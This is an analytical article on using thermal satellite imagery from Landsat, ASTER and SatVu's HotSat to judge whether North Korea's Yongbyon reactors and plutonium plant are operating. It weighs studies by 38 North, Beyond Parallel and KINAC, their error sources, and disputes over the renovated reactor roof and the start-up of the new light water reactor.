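| ASTER | 90 m | 1.2°C | About 16 days | Both | Thermal sensor off for good |
| SatVu's HotSat satellites | About 3.5 m | 10°C, in about 80 pixels | Varies, as customers order images | Both | HotSat-1 failed; HotSat-2 and HotSat-3 in orbit |

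USGS resamples the Landsat images to a 30-metre grid before releasing them. This makes them look sharper than they are, because several neighbouring pixels may come from the same original measurement.

Usable images also require clear skies, so they can come less often than the revisit times suggest. Beyond Parallel's *Yongbyon’s Status during the Trump-Kim Summits* found usable Landsat 8 images for only three of the seven months from March to September 2018, and none from July to September.

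The free images have become worse in recent years. Landsat 7 stopped collecting science data in January 2024, according to USGS's *Landsat 7*. ASTER, a Japanese-American instrument on the Terra satellite, was the usual source of free night images. NASA turned off its thermal sensor on 16 January 2026 because Terra was short of power, and turned off the sensor's temperature control three weeks later, so the sensor can't be used again. That leaves Landsat 8 and 9, which have the largest pixels of the group and normally photograph Yongbyon in the late morning, after the sun has warmed the roofs and riverbanks.

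Commercial thermal images have improved. SatVu, a British company, took sharp thermal images of Yongbyon with its HotSat-1 satellite in late 2023, and 38 North used them to study the ELWR. HotSat-1 lasted only from June to December 2023, according to eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*. Its replacement, HotSat-2, was launched on 30 March 2026. The World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* entry lists its orbit as crossing the equator around noon and midnight. SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reports the first pictures from a third satellite in December. SatVu eventually wants ten satellites and up to 20 passes a day, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* (2026).

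The HotSat satellites use shorter infrared wavelengths than Landsat, around 4 micrometres instead of 11. At 4 micrometres, a one-degree change in temperature changes the radiation by about 4.5 percent, which makes small differences easier to see. But surfaces reflect a lot of sunlight at those wavelengths, so the midnight pictures should be much easier to interpret than the noon ones.

### Early readings, mostly of roofs

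The first thermal studies of Yongbyon concentrated on buildings. 38 North's *Checks and Balances* (2016) used Landsat images from January 2015 to August 2016. Its main finding was that the Radiochemical Laboratory, the plant that separates plutonium, was much warmer in March 2016 than a year earlier, which supported other reports that North Korea was processing spent fuel. The 5 MWe reactor showed no significant change during 2016, and 38 North concluded that it was off or running at low power. There was no unusual heat at the ELWR.

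The study reported some results as percentage differences in Celsius temperature, which have no physical meaning. For example, it described the laboratory as 30 percent warmer than its surroundings in 2015. A roof at 13°C beside ground at 10°C is 30 percent warmer in Celsius, but 11 percent in Fahrenheit and 1 percent in kelvin.

The other difficulty was that sunshine heated the roofs. Dark roofs warmed up in late spring and summer 2015 without any sign of extra activity inside. The laboratory was still warm in August 2016, although photographs suggested that the work there had probably finished. 38 North thought that the work might be continuing, that supporting operations might still be under way, or that the building might be cooling slowly in hot weather. The thermal images couldn't show which explanation was correct.

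A second study, 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Facility* (2017), covered September 2016 to June 2017. Landsat 7 had taken 19 images of the site, and 38 North used ten of them, about one a month. It rejected seven as too cloudy. It avoided Landsat 8 because of a fault that made that satellite's thermal readings less accurate. (Stray light from outside the field of view was reaching the sensor. USGS has since introduced a correction.)

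The area around the 5 MWe reactor was unusually warm in December 2016 and January 2017, which is consistent with the strip of open water that ran through the river ice from the reactor's outlet on 22 January. But the warm area also covered the ELWR, which wasn't finished. 38 North suggested that wind might have carried heated air the 120 to 150 metres between the reactors, or that workers were heating the ELWR to stop its pipes from freezing.

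The wind explanation is possible if the air was full of steam droplets, which radiate well. Clear air is nearly transparent at these wavelengths, so a shallow layer of it would add little. Blurring may have contributed too, since the two reactors were only about two pixels apart. 38 North admitted it was "pushing Landsat data to its limits".

Roof temperature has since become even less useful at the 5 MWe reactor. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* reports that the building has shown no heat since North Korea renovated its exterior in summer 2025, and has sometimes looked colder than the river, even though cooling water has continued to flow. Daily NK thinks insulating cladding on the walls and roof is the most likely explanation. New bare metal sheeting could produce the same reading without insulating the building, because it has low emissivity. Either way, an analyst who looked only at the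 roof could wrongly conclude that the reactor was off.

### Warm water in the river, 2021 and 2022

River water has some advantages over roofs. Its emissivity is high and well known, and the sun warms it slowly. An analyst can also compare water near the outlet with water elsewhere in the same image.

CSIS's Beyond Parallel project first studied a period when the 5 MWe reactor was off. *Thermal Imagery Indicates Activity at Yongbyon Nuclear Reprocessing Facilities* (2021) compared an image from 8 January 2021 with three from March and April. The plutonium plant and the uranium enrichment hall warmed up, but none of the reactors showed unusual heat. The March images also showed heat at a small foundry northwest of the 5 MWe reactor. Since the pixels were fine enough to pick up a hot building of modest size, the lack of unusual heat at the reactors is a little more informative.

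The IAEA reported signs that the 5 MWe reactor was running again from early July 2021, including discharges of cooling water. Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Yongbyon* (2021) then found warm water at its outlet in three images:

- The ASTER image of 12 September, taken at about 10:30 p.m., showed the pattern most clearly because the land had cooled and the river water was warmer.
- The Landsat 7 image of 23 October, taken in the morning, showed a warm area in the river on a cool day.
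- The Landsat 8 image of 16 November, also from the morning, again showed the heat concentrated around the discharge.

The water was up to 4°C warmer than other parts of the river and was warmest near the mouth of the discharge channel. Beyond Parallel called this "clear and conclusive evidence" that the reactor was operating. The case is strong because three different sensors showed warm water in the same place, which a fault in one of them can't explain, and ordinary photographs from the same months showed water coming out there.

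The water was probably more than 4°C warmer than the river when it left the channel, because it then mixed with river water and each pixel averages the warm discharge with the cooler water around it. The 4°C reading therefore isn't the temperature rise across the reactor's condenser. If the water came out 10°C warmer than the river, undiluted discharge covering 40 percent of a pixel would produce the same reading.

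The winter images are harder to judge. Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* (2022) reports temperature differences of up to 3°C in images from 27 January and 4 February 2022. The river had frozen except for a half-circle of open water around the discharge pipe.

The 3°C difference doesn't by itself show that the discharge was warm. Liquid river water can't be much colder than 0°C, but the surface of ice cools with the air above it, so unheated open water at 0°C beside ice at −3°C would give the same difference. The half-circle of open water is better evidence, since something had to keep it from freezing. It was the same size in both images even though the second day was 3.5°C colder, which suggests a steady supply of heat. However, moving water also resists freezing.

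The same problem may affect the largest difference KINAC has reported. Ha and colleagues' earlier analysis found that the river surface near the ELWR's outlet was about 6°C warmer than the surface upstream on 24 December 2023, while the reactor buildings were only about 1°C warmer than their surroundings. If there was ice upstream, part of the 6°C difference was between water and ice.

### KINAC's test at the ELWR

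KINAC's later study avoided ice by using images from April and May. Ha, Jeong and Koh asked whether the temperature difference between the ELWR's intake and outlet was larger on days when water was visibly coming out.

The researchers chose five cloud-free Landsat images from 2022 to 2024. In each, they picked three neighbouring pixels near the intake and three near the outlet, using a sharp photograph as a guide. They converted the pixels to temperatures with the split-window method because it had the smallest stated error. They then averaged each group of three and subtracted the intake average from the outlet average.

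| Date | Satellite | Air temperature | Discharge visible? | Outlet minus intake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2022 | Landsat 9 | 10°C | No | 0.45 to 1.40°C across the first three dates |
| 12 April 2023 | Landsat 8 | 11°C | No | |
| 6 April 2024 | Landsat 9 | 15°C | No photograph; assumed not | |
| 30 April 2024 | Landsat 8 | 18°C | Yes | 2.19 to 2.79°C across the last two dates |
| 16 May 2024 | Landsat 8 | 17°C | Yes | |

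The difference was larger on both days with discharge than on any day without it. The photographs from the two discharge days were taken within about 15 minutes of the thermal images, so the water was almost certainly flowing when Landsat passed over.

Five images are a small sample, however. If discharge had no effect on the readings, the two discharge days would still have the two highest readings by chance one time in ten. KINAC had to assume that there was no discharge on one of the other days, and if that day is excluded, the chance rises to one in six.

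The two discharge days were also the warmest. Sunshine in late April and May heats a bare riverbank more than a river, so if the outlet pixels contained more of the bank than the intake pixels, the temperature difference between them would grow in warm weather even with the pumps off. KINAC's five images can't show whether the discharge or the bank caused the difference, but images from cool days with discharge and warm days without it could.

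The 5 MWe reactor may have affected the result too. In a SatVu image from the night of 6 December 2023, 38 North saw warm water from that reactor drifting along the bank as far as what may be the ELWR's intake. This raises the intake temperature and makes the ELWR's own contribution look smaller. On 26 April 2024, four days before one of KINAC's discharge days, a photograph showed no water leaving the 5 MWe outlet. If that reactor was still off on 30 April, the difference may have been larger partly because the intake water was cooler.

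### Which errors cancel

Ha and colleagues warn that a temperature difference between the intake and the outlet may mean nothing if it is smaller than about 2.2°C, the sum of the split-window method's 1.1°C errors at the two points. The difference was a hundredth of a degree below that threshold on one of the two discharge days and above it on the other.

Adding the errors in this way assumes the worst case, in which one reading is 1.1°C too high and the other is 1.1°C too low. If the two errors were random and unrelated, they would normally be combined as 1.1 × √2, or about 1.6°C.

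But much of the error is probably the same at the outlet and the intake, because the satellite measures both at almost the same moment, with the same instrument and through nearly the same air. If humidity makes the outlet look 1°C too cold, it makes the intake look about 1°C too cold as well, so subtracting one temperature from the other removes most of the error.

A mistake in processing Landsat 9 data shows the same thing on a larger scale. Planet's *Brightness Temperature Fix for Landsat 9 OLI-TIRS Level 1* (2025) explains that the company had been using Landsat 8's constants for Landsat 9 images, which typically put the temperatures off by a few degrees. Such an error would badly distort a measurement of the river's temperature, but would affect the temperature difference between two points in the river much less.

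KINAC's own figures support this. For 16 May 2024, the four conversion methods gave intake temperatures that differed by up to 3.2°C and outlet temperatures that differed by up to 3.9°C. If one method gave the highest reading at both places and another gave the lowest at both, switching between them would change the outlet–intake difference by only 0.7°C.

This also means the split-window method may not have been the best choice. It removes errors caused by the air well, but those mostly cancel in a comparison of two nearby patches of water. It also magnifies random noise, because it multiplies the small difference between two bands. A single band might work just as well for this comparison.

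The errors that don't cancel come from what each pixel covers. KINAC couldn't line up the thermal images and the photographs exactly. If a 100-metre pixel at the outlet lies 20 metres further towards the bank than the analyst thinks, a fifth of it is land instead of river. If that land is 10°C warmer than the water, the reading rises by 2°C, which is about as large as the differences KINAC found on the days with discharge.

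Averaging three pixels doesn't help much with this. Three neighbouring pixels in a row on the resampled grid span 90 metres, less than the width of one original Landsat pixel, so KINAC's average is closer to one measurement than to three.

The average difference on days without discharge is a more useful baseline than zero because it includes any lasting effect of the bank or the dam. Discharge days were 0.8 to 2.3°C warmer than that baseline range. To cause such a rise, undiluted water 10°C warmer than the river would have to fill about 8 to 23 percent of a Landsat pixel, which is plausible for an outlet as large as the ELWR's. A HotSat image taken at midnight would be a much better test, since dozens of its pixels would fit within that water and the sun wouldn't be heating the bank.

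## How often thermal images get the answer right, and what misleads them

KINAC's five images are too few to show how often a thermal image gives the wrong answer. The largest public test is a three-part CSIS study from 2024, Beyond Parallel's *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*. Its analysts collected 29 sets of Landsat 8 and 9 images from January 2022 to March 2024 and looked for unusual warmth at the two reactors. They compared the results with other reports of whether the reactors were running. Many of those reports came from the UN Panel of Experts, which monitored sanctions on North Korea. Others came from the press, interviews and 38 North's observations of water discharge.

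The analysts converted each image to surface temperatures and then normalised them so that a July image could be compared with a January one. A common method is to subtract the scene's average temperature from each reading and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how much temperatures vary across the scene. If the standard deviation is 2°C, a reactor at 24°C in a scene that averages 20°C scores +2, and so does a reactor at −1°C in a scene that averages −5°C.

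Beyond Parallel sorted the reactor results like this:

| Thermal pattern | Reported status | Months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Running | April, June, July, September and December 2022; July, October and December 2023 | 8 |
| Weak | Running | January, May, August and October 2022; March and November 2023; January 2024 | 7 |
| None | Running | February 2023 | 1 |
| Weak or none | Interrupted | November 2022; April and September 2023 | 3 |
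| Strong | Interrupted | – | 0 |

"Running" here means that at least one reactor was on. The study's discussion leaves the other eight months out of these groups.

Beyond Parallel reported no false positives, meaning strong thermal patterns while the reactors were off, but several false negatives, in which a running reactor's pattern was weak or invisible. It concluded that a strong pattern is enough to infer that the reactors are probably running, even without other information, but a weak one doesn't show that they are off.

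### How often the images miss a running reactor

Only half of the 16 months with a running reactor had a strong thermal pattern. With so few months, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 75 percent. The study lists no strong pattern for any of the eight unsorted months, so if a reactor was running in all of them, the detection rate would be only a third. Beyond Parallel's later study of the Trump–Kim summits adds three more misses, from March, April and June 2018.

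Beyond Parallel thinks the most likely reason is that Landsat isn't sensitive enough. A rough calculation supports this. If a reactor building leaked 100 watts through each square metre of a 2,000-square-metre roof, it would lose 200 kilowatts, less than 1 percent of the 5 MWe reactor's heat. Averaged over a Landsat pixel of 10,000 square metres, that heat would raise the temperature reading by only about 1°C.

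Some of the misses may have been correct readings. In the year to August 2024, the IAEA counted one long stoppage at the 5 MWe reactor and eleven that lasted a few days each. If each short stoppage lasted three days, together they would cover 9 percent of the year. An image from one of those days would correctly show a cool reactor, but it would count as a false negative if the reactor was reported to have run that month. Beyond Parallel also notes that heat takes hours or days to build up after a restart.

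The images did badly as a simple yes-or-no test. Counting every strong pattern as "running" and everything else as "off" would have given the right answer in 11 of the 19 sorted months, but always answering "running" would have been right in 16. The images are therefore useful mainly if a strong pattern is a reliable sign that the reactor is running.

### Whether a strong pattern is trustworthy

The study had only three images from times when the 5 MWe reactor was reportedly off. Even if 63 percent of such images showed a strong pattern, a set of three would still have a 5 percent chance of including none. Only eight months had strong patterns, so three months picked at random would include none of them about one time in three.

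The three images also differ in quality. The one from 27 September 2023 is convincing. The UN panel placed an interruption between mid-September and early October, and the IAEA observed a shutdown of up to 26 days around then. A foundry near the reactor was clearly warm in the same image, so the sensor could detect heat at Yongbyon that day.

The reactor's status in the image from 11 November 2022 is less certain. Water was flowing from the outlet on 2 November, and the panel dated the interruption to the middle of the month, so the reactor may still have been running on the 11th.

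The third image was taken on 17 April, but the year is unclear. Beyond Parallel gives the year of the interruption as 2022 in one place and 2023 in another, and also lists April 2022 among the months with strong patterns. The satellites' schedule suggests the image is from 2022. Landsat 9 photographed Yongbyon on 1 April 2022 and returns every 16 days, so it was due on 17 April that year. Neither satellite was due on 17 April 2023.

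But the water observations that Beyond Parallel cites come from an April 2023 report by 38 North. They show the discharge resuming on 12 April and stopping again on 20 April. Even if the image were from 2023, the reactor was probably running when Landsat took it.

The October 2023 image, which is in the "strong" group, may also be a false positive. That year's shutdown lasted into early October, and the satellites passed over on 5, 13, 21 and 29 October. If the image is from the 5th, the reactor may still have been off.

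Two other Beyond Parallel studies provide more images of a stopped reactor. Beyond Parallel had five from December 2018 to May 2019, and Beyond Parallel had four from January to April 2021. None showed a strong pattern at the reactors. The highest false positive rate that is compatible with finding none, at 95 percent confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of images:

| Images of a stopped reactor | Number | Highest compatible false positive rate |
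|---|---|---|
| 2024 study alone | 3 | 63% |
| The nine earlier images and 27 September 2023 | 10 | 26% |
| All of them | 12 | 22% |

Suppose a reactor is equally likely to be on or off, and that thermal images show a strong pattern half the time when it is running. If the false positive rate is 22 percent, a strong pattern raises the chance that the reactor is running from 50 to 69 percent. If the rate is 5 percent, the chance rises to 91 percent. A weak pattern lowers the chance from 50 percent to between 34 and 39 percent. The rule is therefore reasonable, though a strong pattern may be weaker evidence than Beyond Parallel suggests, and a weak one is some evidence that the reactor is off.

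A bigger problem is that nobody has tested the rule in summer, when sunshine heats roofs the most and false positives are most likely. None of the 12 images is from June, July or August, but three of the eight strong patterns are from June or July.

The rule also applies only to the two reactors together, because Landsat can't reliably separate them. The warmth that 38 North found over the unfinished ELWR in the winter of 2016–17 could have led an analyst judging that reactor alone to conclude wrongly that it was running.

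### Who decided what counted as strong

Beyond Parallel gives no temperature or score at which a pattern becomes "strong". It also doesn't report that analysts rated the images before learning whether the reactors were running. Someone who already knows a reactor was on may be more likely to see a faint warm patch as a clear one.

Han and Ha (2023), in *Thermal Infrared Satellite Imagery for Countering Nuclear Proliferation*, reviewed analyses of thermal images for KINAC. They found that some rely only on how warm a facility looks, without reasonable guidelines for deciding whether it is operating, and that major news outlets sometimes repeat the conclusions. They recommended calculating how warm the outside of each type of building should get when it is in use, with upper and lower limits where its design is unknown.

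The reports that Beyond Parallel used to check its images weren't fully independent either. The UN panel relied partly on satellite images, and 38 North's reports came from watching the water. Nobody had the reactors' operating records, so the study measured how well thermal images agree with other outside evidence. Agreement is still useful, since a warm roof and flowing water are different signs, but it can't reveal an error that affects both. If operators ran the pumps on a sunny day with the reactor off, the water and the roof could both wrongly suggest that it was on.

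### Sunshine, rocks and a foundry

The plutonium plant south of the reactors is the clearest example of how the season can mislead readers of thermal images. Beyond Parallel found strong patterns there in 16 of the 26 months it listed. All eight images from December, January and February showed weak patterns, while 16 of the 18 from March to November showed strong ones, so the season alone would have predicted 24 of the 26 results.

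The 16 strong months match the plant's actual activity much less well. Outsiders saw signs that its steam plant was operating from April to October 2022 and again from late June to late August 2023, but seven of the 16 months fall outside those periods.

Beyond Parallel advises caution at this site because the plant has dark roofs and lies in a valley, where warm air lingers on calm days. Normalising the temperatures corrects for the whole scene being warmer in summer, but it doesn't remove these effects. Strong sunshine, for example, still makes dark roofs warmer relative to woods and water. Farmland by the river was also warm on three dates that Beyond Parallel used as examples of strong patterns at the plant.

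In the Trump–Kim study, the plutonium plant looked increasingly warm in February, April and May 2019, after the Hanoi summit failed. Beyond Parallel took this to suggest a restart of "all operations at Yongbyon", even though it found no strong patterns at the reactors and other reports said they were off. It acknowledged that the valley and the roofs might explain the plant's warmth. The arrival of spring could also explain it.

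The reactors' results depend less on the season, since two of their eight strong patterns are from December. In both, warmth also appeared in the river at the discharge point and downstream, where warm water from the reactors would go.

But the river can also produce misleading warm patches. In winter the Kuryong gets shallower, and the sun more easily warms rocks and sand that are exposed or just below the surface. Beyond Parallel gave this explanation for a warm patch just south of the reactors on 11 January 2022, citing ordinary photographs that showed rocks and sand there.

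Sixteen days later, Beyond Parallel treated warmth near the discharge pipe as clear evidence that the 5 MWe reactor was running. Both explanations may be right, but the reactor was reportedly on in both images, so its status doesn't help tell them apart. A night image would help, as would checking whether the warm patch appears in the same place when the reactor is off.

The foundry northwest of the 5 MWe reactor can also cause confusion. It makes metal parts in small forges, and on 1 July 2023 it was warmer than the reactor. In a blurry image, someone could attribute its heat to the wrong building. A very hot foundry can make the reactor look cooler by comparison, especially if the image's colour scale runs from the coldest point to the hottest.

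### Heat at the plutonium plant in 2024

These problems led to a public dispute in 2024. Bruce Songhak Chung, a remote-sensing specialist at the Korea Institute for Security Strategy, writes a column on satellite images for the news site Daily NK. In May, the site's *High resolution satellite imagery suggests North Korea producing fissile materials* reported his finding that the plutonium plant was giving off a lot of heat and was therefore operating.

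38 North disagreed, because the steam plant that serves it was under repair. Satellite images taken through the open roof showed that workers were replacing or refurbishing three or four boilers, as 38 North had reported earlier that month.

Chung replied in Daily NK that the steam plant was only a backup source of electricity. The column also quoted a former North Korean soldier as saying that the plutonium plant wouldn't stop completely for boiler repairs. But this doesn't answer 38 North's objection, because the plutonium plant also needs steam, which Burkhard and Bridges explain is used to remove volatile radioactive products during reprocessing. The IAEA didn't see the steam plant operate between late August 2023 and August 2024.

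Chung also presented a new thermal image, from about 11 a.m. on 17 June. It showed the plutonium plant at 31–32°C, while the area averaged 24°C. Sunshine alone could easily make a dark roof that much warmer on a June morning. Chung cited Beyond Parallel's study as evidence that thermal analysis is generally reliable, but Beyond Parallel had called the plutonium plant the hardest of the study's sites to judge. 38 North's interpretation is more convincing.

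### The reactor roof that went cold

The next dispute was about the 5 MWe reactor building, which looked too cold. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) reports that North Korea refurbished the outside of the building between late April and late July 2025. Years of rust and dirt disappeared from the roof and walls, and nearby support buildings got new roofing. A later 38 North analysis says workers resealed or replaced the reactor's roof and painted its walls. Warm water kept flowing into the river throughout the work.

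The idea that North Korea had also added thermal cladding comes from a column that Chung wrote in Daily NK in November. Chung suggested a layer of urethane foam or similar insulation on the walls and roof, perhaps meant to defeat satellites. A follow-up column in Daily NK added two winter images. Together, the columns give these temperatures:

| Date | Reactor building | Surrounding area | River |
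|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025, before the renovation | 22 to 23°C | Average 19°C | Not given |
| 3 November 2025 | 3 to 4°C | Warmer on average than the reactor | 8°C near the bank |
| 21 December 2025 | −6 to −5°C | −7 to −2°C | −1 to 0°C |
| 22 January 2026 | −15 to −14°C | Average −11°C, lowest −17°C | Not given |

The change from April to November is partly seasonal. The sun was about 58 degrees above the horizon when Landsat passed over in late April but only 33 degrees in early November, so a flat roof received over a third less sunlight in November. Some of the warmth in April probably came from the sun heating a dirty roof.

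Chung called it highly unusual for a running reactor to look so cold. But Beyond Parallel's study had already found no visible heat from the running reactor on 7 February 2023, and only slight warmth on 9 January 2024. So the reactor had failed to stand out before while running, though it may not have looked colder than its surroundings.

In the December image, the reactor was colder than the river. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any roof is colder than a river on a freezing day and the reactor's temperature was within the range of its surroundings. The January image is more interesting because the reactor was 3 to 4°C colder than the area's average.

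Insulation could explain part of this. Suppose the inside of the building is 20°C warmer than the air outside, and the old roof leaked 80 watts of heat per square metre. If the roof's surface loses about 25 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than the air, the leak would make it about 3°C warmer than an unheated roof. Insulation that stopped nine-tenths of the leak would cut that difference to about 0.3°C. But that would only make the reactor look like an unheated building with the same roof, which doesn't easily explain why it was colder than its surroundings during the day.

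Lighter paint could make the roof cooler. If the old roof absorbed 85 percent of sunlight and the new one absorbs 45 percent, the new roof would absorb 180 watts less per square metre in November sunshine of 450 watts per square metre. It would then be about 7°C cooler.

A cold reading could also come from bare metal or aluminium-based paint, which have low emissivity, though most ordinary paints have high emissivity whatever their colour. Near freezing, lowering a roof's emissivity by 0.1 makes it look about 4°C colder.

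Cladding is therefore possible, but paint and new roofing could explain everything Chung found. 38 North saw the refurbishment in photographs, while Chung inferred the insulation from the temperatures and the building's new appearance. No other analyst seems to have publicly supported or disputed the cladding explanation.

Snow could help show whether North Korea has insulated the reactor's roof or only repainted it. On 31 January 2025, before the work began, 38 North saw that the roof was free of snow. In similar weather, snow should now last much longer if the roof is insulated, but still melt quickly if it was only repainted. Snow also has high emissivity, so a thermal image of a snow-covered roof would be less affected by the paint or metal underneath.

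The motive is even less certain than the cladding. North Korea refurbished neighbouring buildings at the same time, as part of a modernisation of Yongbyon that began in 2022. Insulation would also save heat in winter. Leaving the water outlet in plain view made little sense if the purpose was to hide whether the reactor was running. Chung's follow-up column leaves the question open.

Signs of operation continued to appear at the river. A photograph from 3 November, the day of the first cold-roof image, showed foam where water entered the river. In late January 2026, snow and ice melted along the riverbank. Daily NK's *Satellite imagery shows Yongbyon nuclear complex in active modernization phase* reports further discharge on 12 and 28 March. RFA's *Satellite imagery reveals increased activity at North Korean nuclear complex* (2026) describes visible discharge from the 5 MWe reactor from January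 to April.

The water temperature on 3 November is less informative, because Chung doesn't give the temperature upstream and the whole river could plausibly have been at 8°C in early November. The melted ice is better evidence, though not proof.

Insulation can trap the small amount of heat that leaks through a roof, but most of the reactor's heat still has to go into the river. The detection rates from 2022 to 2024 may be too high for the renovated building, since some of the strong patterns behind them came from its old roof. Analysts with a new thermal image of the 5 MWe reactor should first compare the water at the outlet with the water upstream.

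## Deciding whether the new light water reactor was running

The 5 MWe reactor ran for years before its waste heat started going into the river, so analysts know roughly how it looks when it is on. They had no such baseline for the ELWR in 2023. It had never run, and no outsider had seen its finished cooling system. When a lot of water began pouring from its large southern outlet that October, there were three plausible explanations:

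- North Korea was testing the pumps with cold river water.
- It was testing the plant with water heated some other way, without a nuclear reaction.
- The reactor was running.

"Running" here means that the reactor had reached criticality, the state in which its chain reaction sustains itself. A new reactor usually spends months at reduced power after that. The IAEA uses "commissioning" for both the tests before criticality and the slow increase in power afterwards, which explains only some of the public disagreement about the ELWR.

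### Earlier false alarms

In early 2018, more than five years before the ELWR started, some analysts thought it might be close to starting. Writers at Jane's, a defence publisher, noticed what might have been a wisp of gas from its ventilation stack and suggested that it was a sign of "pre-operations testing". 38 North's *Not So Fast* (2018) replied that the operators might only be trying out a ventilation or pressure-relief system, which wouldn't mean that start-up came next. A few weeks later, Albright and Burkhard also thought that testing might have begun.

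The next signs came in 2022, when a UN member state reported possible tests of the cooling system in July and the IAEA saw signs of tests in July, late September and early October. Lewis and Schmerler matched these reports to images from 22 July, 18 and 30 September, and 19 October, all of which showed water coming out. One would expect pump tests to produce short bursts of water, and the IAEA interpreted the bursts as tests.

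### Seventy-three days of water

The water that appeared in October 2023 kept flowing. Lewis and Schmerler list 58 images, taken on 36 different days from 10 October to 21 December, and all of them show a discharge. The longest stretch without an image is four days. If the flow had been off on a random 8 percent of days, the chance that the images would miss every stoppage is only about 5 percent, so any stoppages were probably few or short.

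It is less clear when the steady flow began. A sharp Maxar image from 4 October shows a discharge, but a coarser image taken the same day by one of Planet's small Dove satellites doesn't. The flow may have been too small for the Dove to pick up, or it may have started or stopped between the two passes. Another sharp Maxar image, from 7 October, shows no water, so the steady flow probably began between 7 and 10 October.

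Lewis and Schmerler considered it significant that the water came from the large southern outlet, because they thought earlier discharges had come only from the small northern one. 38 North disagrees, saying the southern outlet had also released water from time to time before October. Discharge from the southern outlet was therefore less novel than Lewis and Schmerler suggest, but the steady flow was new.

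Seventy-three days is a long time to test pumps for leaks, but a cautious operator with a new plant might do it. The photographs of flowing water couldn't show whether the water was warm. Lewis and Schmerler also reported steam above the outlet and from the turbine hall, and concluded that the reactor was likely operating.

The IAEA was more cautious at first. On 22 November its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that the strong outflow was consistent with commissioning. A month later the IAEA (2023) announced that the water was warm, which was "indicative the reactor has reached criticality", though it couldn't confirm the reactor's status without access. The evidence, given in the IAEA's August 2024 report, was that ice had melted in the river and steam was rising from the outflow during a cold spell in mid-December.

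Others described the finding more confidently. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, says the finding came from satellite temperature data and calls the warm water "proof" that the reactor had reached a high temperature. Park and Glaser (2024), in *Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production*, write that hot effluent seen in October 2023 "confirmed" that the reactor was operating. But warm water only shows that something was heating it. To conclude that the reactor had gone critical, the IAEA had to rule out other sources of heat, and it doesn't explain in its published statements how it did that.

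### What the thermal images showed

The best evidence that the water was warm comes from SatVu's HotSat-1 satellite. 38 North's January 2024 analysis used its images from 28 October, 23 November and 6 December 2023, which showed a plume of warm water at the ELWR's southern outlet. The plume was especially clear at night, when sunshine couldn't have caused it, and was larger and warmer than the one from the 5 MWe reactor.

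This makes the cold-water explanation very unlikely. Pumps add almost no heat. Even if all the energy needed to lift water 20 metres became heat, it would warm the water by only 0.05°C.

A better objection is that the ELWR's pumps were drawing in water that its neighbour had already warmed. On 6 December the 5 MWe reactor's plume reached what may be the ELWR's intake. But that water loses heat and mixes with colder water on its way downstream, so the ELWR couldn't have discharged it warmer than it left the 5 MWe reactor unless something at the ELWR was adding heat. (The comparison isn't perfect, because even HotSat-1's 3.5-metre pixels would make a very narrow stream look cooler than it was.)

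The size of the plume also gives a rough idea of how much heat the discharge carried. If the ELWR's discharge had both a greater flow and a greater temperature rise than the 5 MWe reactor's, it carried more heat. The 5 MWe reactor puts about 20 megawatts of heat into the river at full power, so the ELWR's discharge may have carried more than that. However, some of the heat could have come from the 5 MWe reactor through the intake, and nobody outside North Korea knows how much power that reactor was producing that day.

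### The cool dome

The ELWR's buildings were harder to explain. 38 North saw warm buildings, steam from the turbine hall and a warm plume together at the 5 MWe reactor, but only the plume at the ELWR. The ELWR's reactor dome and turbine hall were much cooler than the buildings at the 5 MWe reactor, and the only warm spot was at what appeared to be the switchyard, where the plant connects to the power grid. 38 North also didn't see the steam from the turbine hall that Lewis and Schmerler reported.

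The buildings explain part of the difference. The ELWR's containment has concrete walls about 0.9 metres thick, and the 5 MWe reactor has no containment. 38 North doubted that the concrete could hide the heat altogether, and a rough calculation supports that doubt. If the air were at 40°C inside and 0°C outside, about 60 watts would pass through each square metre of concrete, making the outside of the dome about 2°C warmer than an unheated one. Heat takes days to pass through a wall that thick, but it had had plenty of time by 6 December. If ventilation kept the inside at 20°C, however, the dome would be only about 1°C warmer, which would be easy to miss next to a leaky old building with hot machinery in it.

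One of 38 North's two explanations for the cool buildings was that the reactor was running at low power. New reactors usually take six months to a year to reach full power, and the ELWR was at most two months into that process.

Low power doesn't explain the cool dome well, though. The water in a pressurised water reactor is normally close to its full operating temperature even at low power, so the pipes inside the containment would leak about as much heat at a fifth of full power as at full power.

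The other explanation was that North Korea was still testing the plant before starting the reactor. 38 North suggested that a temporary oil heater could be warming water that circulated through the turbine system, which the operators hadn't yet connected to the reactor. This would warm the discharge but leave the dome cool. Grid electricity used to run the tests could explain the hot spot at the switchyard.

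A heater would explain the cool dome but not the cool turbine hall, since the hot water would be circulating there. Heat in the switchyard doesn't help much either, because a transformer warms up under a heavy load whether electricity is coming in or going out, and a reactor that is just starting up also needs grid power for its pumps.

38 North was also cautious because no inspector has ever confirmed where the ELWR's pipes go, and because North Korea had been slow to finish the cooling system and might have had trouble making the fuel. 38 North concluded that the plant "may be undergoing pre-operational testing or is in the early stages of operation".

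### Could an oil heater have done it?

Suppose that one cubic metre of water a second was coming out of the outlet and that it was 5°C warmer than when it went in. Both numbers are assumptions, since nobody has published a measurement of either. The heat required is:

1,000 kg/s × 4.19 kJ/kg per °C × 5°C = 20,950 kW, or about 21 MW

This is close to the 20 megawatts suggested by the comparison with the 5 MWe reactor.

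Burning a kilogram of fuel oil releases about 42 megajoules, so a heater would need half a kilogram of oil a second, or 43 tonnes a day. Over the 73 days covered by Lewis and Schmerler's images, it would burn about 3,100 tonnes, or about 3,700 tonnes if the boiler were 85 percent efficient.

A boiler that size is possible, since companies rent out boilers of about 20 megawatts on trailers. But using one to warm a river would take a lot of fuel. Even the lower figure is about 4 percent of all the refined oil that UN sanctions allow North Korea to import in a year.

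Bringing in that much oil would also be hard to hide:

- A tanker truck carries about 20 tonnes, so the heater would need two or three deliveries a day, and about 155 in total.
- Storing all the oil in advance would take a tank about 20 metres across and 11 metres high.
- The boiler would need a chimney, and two to four megawatts of waste heat would leave through it. HotSat-1 should have seen that easily, particularly at night.

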